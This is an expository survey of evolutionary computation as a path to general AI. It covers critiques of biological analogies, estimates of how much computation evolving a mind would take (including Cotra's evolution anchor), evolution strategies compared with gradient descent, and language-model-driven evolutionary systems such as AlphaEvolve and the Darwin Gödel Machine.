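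Toffoli saw a natural solution in symbiosis, a close partnership between different organisms. For example, complex cells arose from a partnership between different bacteria. Each partner had already evolved to meet its own needs, so the combination needed only fine tuning. This reverses the usual approach in AI, where a programmer starts with a main goal and divides it into smaller ones. However, nobody can predict what the partners will become.

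Simulating symbiosis does not guarantee a major transition either. Tierra's programs evolved to depend on one another without forming a new kind of organism. Biologists can describe the major transitions but, according to Miikkulainen and Forrest, cannot yet explain how they happened in enough detail for a programmer to copy them. This problem affects any form of artificial evolution. A simulation might still produce a major transition by itself, but its designer would not know which conditions to provide.

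### How much a model needs

Reimers and Hintze, two biologists at Michigan State University, argued that researchers learned a great deal about evolution from computer models because the models were simple. Each new complication is another factor the experimenter has to control. But they thought that the usual assumption of one gene for each trait, which suits bacteria fairly well, would not be enough for their field's future work.

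The simple models were enough like nature to run into some of the same problems. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, notes that researchers in biology and computing discovered several phenomena in parallel. These included the problem of evolvability, which concerns whether random changes can produce improvements at all, and genetic robustness, the ability of an organism or program to keep working despite mutations. The hitchhiking on the Royal Road is also a problem in nature.

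The analogy was useful for studying how selection and mutation behave, but using it to build a mind requires knowing which parts of evolution made minds possible. Biologists disagree even about what made life more complex. Lehman and Stanley cite several who doubt that selection was the main cause. One of them, Stephen Jay Gould, argued that life began near the minimum complexity a cell needs, so random changes could make it much more complex but hardly any simpler. The complexity of the most complex organisms would then rise over time even if selection did not favour complexity.

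This view is controversial, but if it is correct, a program that selects more strongly may be copying the wrong part of evolution. The later work had not removed the guesswork Hillis warned about in 1988.

### Resemblance is not a reason

In November 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, attacked the common argument behind such analogies, that a new machine will do something because it resembles an older thing that does it. He pointed out that flapping machines resembled birds but did not fly. The Wright brothers could explain how a wing produces lift, and their aeroplane would have flown just as well if birds had never existed.

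Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, listed evolution with four other proposals for creating AI, including scanning the brain and waiting for the internet to become intelligent. He thought all five appealed to people who wanted to believe they could build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence. The usual argument for evolution was that it is the only method known to have produced general intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted that evolving an AI would work eventually, although it might take a computer the size of the Moon. But he complained that people used this possibility to avoid studying how intelligence works.

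In the November essay, Yudkowsky mainly criticised neural networks. He wrote that networks trained by gradient descent had little in common with brains except a web of connections, and asked why people did not compare them with an earthworm's brain. Such networks later became the basis of the most capable AI systems. His readers still disagree about whether he expected them to fail or only criticised a bad reason for expecting them to succeed.

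His argument supports only the more modest reading. If resemblance to the brain is no reason to expect a method to succeed, its absence does not imply failure. Likewise, the objection removes one reason for confidence in any form of artificial evolution, including genetic algorithms, but does not show that the method will fail. It also does not apply to other kinds of evidence, such as Jansen and Wegener's proof that crossover helps on a particular problem.

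Yudkowsky also suggested that the brain's abilities might be due entirely to the selection pressure that shaped them, not to neurons. This is awkward for a critic of artificial evolution, because selection is what a genetic algorithm copies. But the method still doesn't look easy, because if the total amount of selection is what matters, a run of a few thousand generations on a small population may supply only a tiny part of the selection that shaped the brain.

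### When metaphor replaces analysis

Biological language caused a different problem in optimisation research. In *Metaheuristics* (2013, in print 2015), Sörensen, an operations researcher at the University of Antwerp, complained about a flood of supposedly new metaheuristics (general frameworks for designing search programs) named after bees, frogs, bats, water drops and even empires. He thought the field had gone from using metaphors as inspiration to using them as justification.

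His main example was harmony search, a 2001 method based on jazz musicians playing together. A "harmony" is a candidate solution, a "note" is the value of one variable, and the "harmony memory" is a population. In 2010 Weyland argued that, without the musical terms, the method was a special case of an evolution strategy from 1973. That strategy keeps a set of solutions, makes one new solution at a time and drops the worst.

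One of the inventors of harmony search replied that he could not find the older method on Wikipedia. Over the next two years, Google Scholar results for harmony search rose from about 500 to nearly 3,000.

The new names also made poor comparisons easy to overlook. Sörensen and a colleague reviewed methods for designing water networks, including genetic algorithms, a frog-leaping algorithm and a variant of harmony search. One method took almost seven pages to explain, but none could beat a simple procedure that can be described in a single paragraph.

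Sörensen thought more highly of genetic algorithms than of harmony search. He thought natural evolution had been by far the most successful metaphor in the field, and that many of the components it inspired were truly new. But he also wrote that by the later 1990s the promise of a method that would work on any problem had faded. Methods that exploited the details of a problem almost always did better than methods that ignored them.

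Many more such methods appeared after his paper. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) wrote that the early nature-inspired methods had a sound motivation and clearly added new ideas, but they could not say this of most of the hundreds that followed. *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action* (2022) likewise criticized many of these methods for having no clear purpose except to get their inventors published. *Towards Rigorous Foundations for Metaheuristic Research* accepted metaphors as a source of ideas but not as the only reason to publish, and recommended describing the methods mathematically.

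This objection is about how people describe and defend an algorithm, so it does not show that evolving a mind is impossible. But Sörensen's advice to use ordinary terms is a good test of the claims from the 1990s. Described without the biological words, the procedure itself gives no reason to expect a mind. A supporter has to give one, either by explaining what would score well and why small changes would keep improving the scores, or by arguing that a computer could run a search on something like nature's scale.

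## How much evolution would have to be simulated: estimates from 2007 to 2026

Natural selection acted on a planet full of animals for hundreds of millions of years. From 2007 onwards, several writers tried to estimate how much of this process a computer would have to repeat to produce a mind. Their estimates differ by many powers of ten, mainly because nobody knows which parts a designer could skip.

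### How fast a useful gene spreads

Population geneticists have simple formulas for the speed of selection. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, used them to argue that people should not look to evolution for lessons in design. Suppose that animals with a new gene leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as the rest. In a population of N, a gene that does spread takes about this many generations to reach every member:

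2 ln(N) / s

| Advantage of the gene | Population | Generations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 100,000 | 768 |
| 3% | 500,000 | 875 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2,763 |

At 25 years per generation, the last case takes about 69,000 years.

Most useful mutations disappear while they are still rare. The chance that a new one spreads is about twice its selective advantage, or 6% for a mutation with a 3% advantage. If copying errors affect one letter in 100 million, a population of a million will produce a given mutation about once in 100 generations. On average, about 1,700 generations will pass before a copy appears that spreads.

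Genes that depend on each other spread even more slowly. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading through the population is 0.1%. In practice, B is unlikely to spread until A is common, so a mechanism with many such parts may take millions of years to evolve.

A reader replied to Yudkowsky that a slow search is still worth running if each test takes little enough computation. At five milliseconds per generation, roughly the speed of Hillis's sorting programs, 2,763 generations take 14 seconds. With a population of a million, those generations require nearly three billion tests. A computer can manage that many if each test only sorts a short list, but the number becomes an obstacle if each candidate has to grow up and learn something.

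The formulas also follow one gene at a time, whereas sexual recombination lets selection act on many genes at once. The physicist David MacKay compared selection with and without sex in a model where each gene adds to fitness independently. Without sex, all new variety comes from mutation. Most mutations to a good genome are harmful, so the mutation rate has to stay low and progress is slow.

Recombination produces variety without this damage. Suppose two equally fit parents differ at 10,000 positions, and each has the better version at half of them. A child that inherits each position at random from either parent will have about 5,000 of the better versions, with a typical variation of 50. If the better half of such children survive, they will average about 40 more good versions than their parents. With a million differing positions, the typical variation is 500 and the gain about 400. The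 gain grows with the square root of the genome's length, which can make sexual populations evolve thousands of times faster than asexual ones when genomes are long.

This advantage shrinks when genes interact or the population becomes too uniform, as the tests of genetic algorithms in the 1990s showed. Yudkowsky's figures therefore understate how fast selection can be, and MacKay's model may overstate how fast it would be on a problem like intelligence.

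### Replaying a billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom took a different approach and counted brains instead of genes. Scoring intelligence would plausibly mean simulating how each brain develops, learns and thinks, so they estimated the cost of running every nervous system on Earth for a billion years:

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ in total. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
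2. Birds, mammals, reptiles, small crustaceans and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵ neurons alive at once.
3. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer has to run 10⁹ times faster than life. Each second it must simulate 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neuron-seconds, meaning one neuron for one second each.
4. The last step is to multiply by the number of floating-point operations it takes to simulate one neuron for one second.

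| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron-second | Computing speed required (FLOPS) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed model with many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

The inputs therefore give a range of 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ in two places in the copy on Bostrom's website that carries the journal citation. Their upper end matches the inputs, but their lower end is a thousand times too small. Applying the reduction for abstract models twice would give 10³¹, but they do not show this step.

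The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, it would take almost exactly 100 years to reach 10³¹ FLOPS, about 120 to reach 10³⁴, and nearly 190 to reach 10⁴⁴.

### What a designer could skip

Simulating evolution exactly as it happened would waste computation. Computers run on electricity, so a simulation does not need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Much of natural selection was unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Even where intelligence helped, a larger brain used more energy and took longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment few animals lived long enough to benefit from learning.

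A designer could reward intelligence directly, with gradually harder tests. The program could also avoid repeating mutations that had always been lethal, and stop the population from settling on a poor solution. Testing an animal's abilities might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime.

Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings might come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This makes an enormous difference:

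| Savings | Starting from 10³⁴ FLOPS | Starting from 10⁴⁴ FLOPS |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10²⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10²⁴ | 10³⁴ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10⁹ | 10¹⁹ |

An ordinary computer could do 10⁹ operations a second by about 2000, but no foreseeable machine could do 10³⁹. Choosing between these rows requires knowing how much of natural selection contributed to intelligence. Evolution is known to have produced human-level intelligence only once, and nobody can rerun it without the parasites to see whether it would still have produced it.

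The estimate also leaves out the bodies and the world that the simulated animals need. Simulating physics in full detail would take an infeasible amount of computation, and using real robots might take millions of years, because they could move and reproduce only at ordinary speed. Shulman and Bostrom expected that an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. But they doubted that all the possible reductions in computation together would be enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

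### Would evolution succeed again?

These figures assume that one Earth's worth of evolution is enough. If only one in a thousand planets with life produces human-level intelligence, a simulation would need about a thousand times as much computation to have a good chance. People cannot infer the odds from their own existence, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to consider the question, however rare those planets are (an observation selection effect).

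Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. A person who knows this then learns that their room is one of the first ten.

- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 1% are. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely.
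- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person's existence is itself evidence that many people exist. Before learning the room number, the person should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then cancels this out and leaves the odds even.

The second principle strongly favours easy evolution, because there would be vastly more observers if intelligence appeared on most living planets than if it appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under this principle, someone who started out undecided should consider easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, and hardly any biological evidence could change that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a question about biology this way.

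Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we cannot infer from human existence how likely intelligence was to evolve, since every civilisation finds that it evolved. Events that were not necessary for humans to exist are better evidence, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, which Moravec had stressed. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so getting from simple nerves to a clever animal is less likely to take extraordinary luck. But this is not evidence of how hard it was for an animal as clever as a crow to become as clever as a human. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, though humans may have prevented a second case by taking over the planet.

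The timing provides another clue. The Earth may be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, with 1.1 billion still to come, so people appeared about four fifths of the way through. Suppose intelligence required n "hard steps" in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. Among the few planets that complete them all in time, the share that finish in the first four fifths is about 0.8ⁿ:

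| Hard steps | Planets that finish this early |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | about 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Under this model, human history probably did not involve dozens of hard steps, and at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. But the calculation limits only the number of hard steps, and any one of them could still be arbitrarily improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced this reasoning, thought the timing suggested that intelligent life was rare.

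Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. The argument gets strong support from the Self-Indication Assumption and mixed, perhaps moderate, support without it. Programmers may also be able to avoid some of the hard steps. If the hard step was the origin of cells or nerves, they can start with artificial neurons.

### What evolution had programmed by 2018

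By 2018, evolutionary methods had not produced, from scratch and without human help, even a program that would take an experienced programmer an hour to write. Most published successes improved an existing design or program, or solved a small problem that takes a person only a few lines of code. This suggests that computing power was not the only obstacle, since evolved software should otherwise have become much more complicated as computers improved.

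The search could become much harder as the desired output got longer. Becker and Gottschlich's AI Programmer, a genetic algorithm that writes short programs, took 5,700 generations to evolve one that printed "hi". It took 6,057,200 generations, more than a thousand times as many, to evolve one that printed "I love all humans", which is about eight times as long.

Lack of computing power is a plausible explanation for this record, but not the only one. As with Toffoli's camera, the fitness function for a complicated program may be as hard to write as the program itself. Faster computers do not solve that problem, and estimates of the computing power needed to simulate brains do not account for it.

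### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that might raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. She compared several quantities from biology, which she called anchors, including all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons.

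Cotra starts from the appearance of neurons about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She takes the nematode, a small worm, as the typical animal because most animals through that time were tiny. With about 10²¹ animals alive at once and 10⁴ FLOPS for each, the total rate is 10²⁵ FLOPS. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This is close to the lowest version of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, in which a computer running at 10³⁴ FLOPS for a year would carry out 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. The agreement depends on using very simple models of neurons. With the most detailed models, the total would be about 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

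| Cotra's anchor | Median computation, with the methods of 2020 (FLOP) |
|---|---:|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ |
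| Evolution of all animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The evolution anchor requires the most computation, and Cotra did not think it the most likely. She used it almost as an upper limit, giving about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough. She could understand an estimate of 75%, but not one of 50% or lower.

Her main evidence was that AI had already achieved a lot with far less computation. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP. By her estimate, animal brains combined would perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She also expected designers to need smaller populations than nature, and to measure ability with less noise than natural selection, which acts through survival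 and reproduction.

### Does 10⁴¹ set an upper limit?

Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra's figure covers the brains but not the world around them. The computation needed for that world depends on how detailed it has to be. Adding 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPS for it would raise the total by only 40%. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPS for every plot of ten metres by ten, a small fraction of what a modern graphics card provides. This might be enough for a simple video game, but divided among 10²¹ worms it allows only 4,000 operations a second for the surroundings of each one. If the worms needed realistic soil and chemistry, simulating the world could take far more computation than simulating the brains.

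In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt set out to pursue Sempere's objection but found it hard to make progress. They instead estimated an upper limit by converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation. The limit was 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the efficiency of the human body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using that of the brain, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

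These limits are hard to reconcile with that description. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations take about 10²⁷ joules, which sunlight delivers to the Earth in roughly two centuries. Ahuja and Schmidt must therefore have left out nearly all the sunlight since the first neurons, or assumed a much less efficient brain. Unless there is a good reason for either choice, their calculation offers little independent support for 10⁴¹. They published it as a draft and warned that they had not fully checked it.

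Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He recalls that around 2006 someone on the internet estimated the computation behind human evolution at about 10⁴³ operations and concluded that general AI was a long way off. He dismissed the figure at the time as absurdly high. He reasoned that evolving a mind would take an enormous amount of computation, that the method appealed mainly because nobody had to know how to design a mind, and that researchers were bound to find a method that needed less computation as they learned more.

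Yudkowsky also thought the comparison itself was invalid. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people can see that brains and computers use energy differently. He argued that they use computation differently too, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

The essay is a dialogue, and Yudkowsky wrote Open Philanthropy's replies himself. The best reply defends Cotra's estimates for neural networks. If her method would work with the stated amount of computation and researchers will find methods that need less, her estimate is a useful upper limit. If her method would not work even with that much computation, Yudkowsky cannot be sure that her estimate is too high. Yudkowsky's character admits that there is "some justice to that" and separates his two claims. He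 thinks biological estimates give very little information about when AI will arrive, and he has other reasons to expect it sooner than Cotra did.

The same reply applies to the evolution anchor. The 10⁴¹ operations that evolution needed are some evidence about the scale of the problem, but they do not guarantee that people could produce a mind with the same number, since they might choose the wrong environment or fitness function. Yudkowsky himself allowed such figures a limited use. He suggested that anyone who insisted on them should picture a scale running from the computation evolution used down to the computation needed to run one brain. Better knowledge moves AI towards the lower end, and he thought gradient descent had already moved it ten orders of magnitude.

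### Against the largest training runs

The research institute Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOPS, that is enough computation to simulate about 50 seconds of animal evolution. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger than the Grok 4 run.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025 as the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, AI chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. To perform 10⁴¹ operations, these chips would have to run constantly at full speed for nearly two trillion years, more than 100 times the age of the universe.

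The compute used in the largest training runs for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this continued, it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, but much of the growth comes from buying more chips and electricity. OpenAI's power use roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. After another 20 years of tripling, the company would need more power than the Earth receives from the Sun.

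Training on this comparatively small scale has produced models that write, program and solve hard problems in many subjects. This supports Yudkowsky's view that AI needs far less computation than evolution used, and Cotra's decision to treat evolution's total as close to an upper limit. But the comparison favors the models because, unlike a simulation that started with worms, they could learn from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved and whose knowledge had built up over thousands of years.

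The gap also gives a rough idea of how much more efficient than nature artificial evolution would have to be. On Cotra's figure, evolving a mind with the computation that went into Grok 4 would mean reducing the computation nature needed by about 14 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would still leave 20,000 times as much computation as that training run used. A reduction of 25 would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a computer doing a billion operations a second could finish in four months. Such computers have been common since about 2000 and nobody has evolved a mind on one, so known methods evidently do not achieve a reduction that large.

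## Evolutionary search in the age of large neural networks, 2012 to 2026

Today's most general AI systems are large neural networks trained mainly by gradient descent. Researchers had trained networks this way since the 1980s, but they didn't have enough data and computing power to show how well it could work until around 2012. They showed it first in image recognition and later in language models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text that people wrote, and gradient descent changes the model's weights to make the right answer more likely. Evolutionary search could in principle have found those weights too, but it would have needed far more computation.

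### What one test reveals

Gradient descent works out how to change each weight by going through the network's calculation backwards. Take a network with only two weights, a = 3 and b = 1, which multiplies its input by a and the result by b. An input of 2 gives an output of 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 4² = 16. The backward pass then goes like this:

1. A small increase in the output reduces the error by 8 times as much.
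2. The output is b × 6, so a small increase in b reduces the error by 8 × 6 = 48 times as much.
3. The output is also a × 2 × 1, so a small increase in a reduces the error by 8 × 2 × 1 = 16 times as much.

Raising b by 0.01 should therefore reduce the error by about 0.48, and the actual reduction is 0.476. The computer calculates the 8 once and uses it for both weights. In a large network, it reuses most of the calculations across weights in this way.

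According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), finding the slope for every weight takes less than six times as many operations as running the calculation once, and typically two or three times as many. In a test with 50 variables, finding the slopes this way took 1.96 times as long as a single run, while estimating them by changing the variables one at a time took 28.6 times as long. The limit on operations does not depend on the number of parameters, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the "cheap gradient principle".

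A mutant costs one run and returns one score. Evolution strategies get more out of each run by changing all the weights at once and combining the scores. The version that OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, used in 2017 estimates the best direction as follows:

g = (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of mutants.
- εᵢ is a list of random numbers for mutant i, one for each weight.
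- σ is the size of the mutations. If θ is the list of current weights, mutant i has the weights θ + σεᵢ.
- Fᵢ is the score of mutant i.
- g is the estimated direction. The program adds a small multiple of g to θ and begins again.

Suppose there is only one weight, σ is 0.1, and two mutants with ε = 1 and ε = −1 score 5 and 3. Then g = (5 − 3) / (2 × 0.1) = 10, which is the slope between the two points.

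With a million weights, each score reflects a million changes at once, so it carries very little information about any one of them. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give a formula for the noise in the estimate when mutants come in opposite pairs and the score changes at a steady rate:

(noise / gradient)² = (number of weights + 1) / (number of pairs)

For a network with a million weights, the costs compare like this:

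| Method | Cost, in runs of the network |
|---|---:|
| Backward pass, including the run before it | 2 to 3 |
| Changing each weight separately | 1,000,001 |
| Random mutations, with noise as large as the gradient | about 2 million |
| Random mutations, with noise a tenth as large | about 200 million |

But an estimate of the gradient can be useful even when it is inaccurate. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) trained a network of 3,274,634 weights to recognise handwritten digits, using 10,000 mutants for each step. The estimated direction had a correlation of only 3.9% with the true gradient. Kaya and Hashemi's formula predicts the same figure if the mutants were 5,000 pairs with opposite mutations, as OpenAI's were.

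After 2,000 steps, the network trained by evolution recognised 96.99% of the digits, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. Most of the noise in evolution's steps cancels out over time, while the small part of each step that points the right way adds up. However, evolution needed 20 million runs, while gradient descent needed the equivalent of 4,000 to 6,000.

### Atari and the revival of 2017

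Gradient descent loses some of this advantage in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, for example by playing a video game. Nobody supplies the right move at each moment, and the computer usually cannot calculate a gradient through the game's rules. The usual methods therefore estimate a gradient from the results of different actions, and these estimates are noisy too.

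In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) compared OpenAI's evolutionary method with A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, on 51 Atari games. The evolutionary method scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. On most games it needed three to ten times as much playing experience to match A3C, but it used about the same total computation because it didn't need backward passes.

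Its practical advantage was that it was easy to divide among many computers. Each processor could recreate the others' mutations from shared random numbers, so they only had to exchange scores. With 720 processors, training took about an hour per game, compared with a day for A3C. A simulated human figure learned to walk in 11 hours on one machine and in ten minutes on 80.

The choice of network still mattered. In some games, mutants of the standard network made the same move whatever was on the screen, so their scores did little to guide the search. Salimans and colleagues changed how the network scaled its signals, which made its moves depend more on what was on the screen.

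In most evolutionary algorithms, the fittest candidates become parents. OpenAI's method instead merges all the mutants, good and bad, into one new set of weights. For this reason, Such, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber regarded it as a gradient method in *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017). They tested a plain genetic algorithm on networks with more than four million weights. They kept a population of about 1,000, made mutated copies of the best networks, and carried the single best one over unchanged.

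On 13 Atari games, A3C got the top score on four, while the genetic algorithm, OpenAI's method and DQN (another reinforcement learning method) got it on three each. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on a powerful desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days. But DQN's scores came from runs with a fifth as much play, so the scores were not quite comparable.

Random search, which makes no use of earlier attempts, also beat DQN on three games, A3C on six and OpenAI's method on three. This suggested to Such and colleagues that gradients can mislead a search. Some of the games may also have been easy enough for a lucky guess to do well, which would make them a weak test of any method.

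Such and colleagues left crossover out of their genetic algorithm for simplicity, so the best-known success of a genetic algorithm in modern neural networks did not use the operation on which Holland had built his theory. Crossover is especially difficult with neural networks because two networks can do the same job with their weights arranged differently, so combining half of one with half of the other may produce a network that does nothing useful.

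### Stanley and Clune restate the argument

Kenneth Stanley, who had worked on the Uber study and on novelty search, argued for neuroevolution in *Neuroevolution*, a 2017 O'Reilly article for programmers. He called the field "the only branch of AI with an actual proof of concept", because brains evolved. This repeats the first step of the 1990s argument but does not address the others. Brains also learn during their lifetimes, so they are equally a proof of concept for networks that learn.

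Stanley acknowledged that the field had far to go. His own program, NEAT, had a separate gene for every connection, so it would need about 100 trillion mutations to reach the 100 trillion connections of a human brain. At one mutation a second, that would take about three million years, which is far too long, although Stanley overstated it when he wrote that the Sun would burn out first. He thought the answer was a more compact genetic code, and he suggested that evolution might design a network's structure while gradient descent set the weights.

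Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) developed this division of labour into a plan for general AI. An "AI-generating algorithm" would have an inner loop, in which a network learns, and an outer loop, which searches for better learners. The outer loop would improve the structure of the networks, the way they learn, and the environments in which they learn. Clune thought improving the environments would be the hardest.

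Clune argued, much as Hillis had, against what he called the manual approach, in which researchers would have to find dozens or hundreds of components of intelligence and then combine them, perhaps in a project the size of the Apollo programme. He pointed out that in computer vision, systems that learned everything had overtaken those with hand-designed parts, and he expected the same to happen in the design of AI itself. He also argued that his approach was the only one certain to be possible, because evolution had already produced intelligence that way.

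He wrote that evolution "is not required" for the outer loop, since other methods, including gradient methods, could do the same job. This makes the plan more flexible than the one from the 1990s but weakens the appeal to nature, because the further the outer loop departs from natural evolution, the less evolution's success is evidence that it will work.

Clune also saw that nobody could select for intelligence directly. An IQ test would be useless for breeding intelligence from bacteria, since every organism would score zero until one about as clever as a child had evolved. Competition between learners would not be enough either if their environment stayed the same. A program that plays Go against itself gets better at Go but will never learn to write poetry. He therefore wanted the system to invent new environments as its learners improved, though he did not know how to score an environment.

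Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was very unsure. He expected the manual approach to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. The language models that followed only partly matched either approach. People designed their structure and training method, but did not have to build and join a separate module for each ability. The models learned many abilities together from human writing, which supplied the varied problems that Clune had hoped an algorithm would invent.

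### Programs that a language model rewrites

Once language models could write code, they could take over the job of mutation. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to Evolution through Large Models, an earlier system that used them as "intelligent mutation operators". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced the best-known example, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its procedure:

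1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system takes programs from its database and includes them in prompts for language models.
3. The models write changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The best of the correct programs go into the database, and the system returns to step 2.

The system can keep the database varied by letting several groups of programs evolve separately, or by saving the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on using AlphaEvolve, calls the evaluator the "fitness function" and compares the loop to natural selection.

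AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matching the best known result for 38 and improving on it for 14.

Google also uses the results in its own computers. According to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), AlphaEvolve produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which Google tested in a simulator and then adopted across its fleet. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, Google's language model, so evolutionary search has helped make gradient descent more efficient.

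Other groups soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the approach to a combinatorics problem whose goal is to fit as many ones as possible into a table without creating certain forbidden patterns.

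These problems suit the method because a computer can score an answer quickly and exactly. But writing the scoring rule can be hard, as Toffoli had warned. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evolves a program that changes its own code. It began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it.

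In each round, the system chooses an agent to be a parent, favoring those that score well on a set of programming tasks and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive. Weaker agents stay in the archive too, because one of them may lead to a better one.

After 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The improvements included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs. The first agent was deliberately basic, so human programmers might have added some of these improvements anyway.

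The language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents never changed, so the system improved the tools around the model without making the model itself more intelligent. Later systems have changed other parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the procedure that makes the changes.

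### Evolving the weights of a language model

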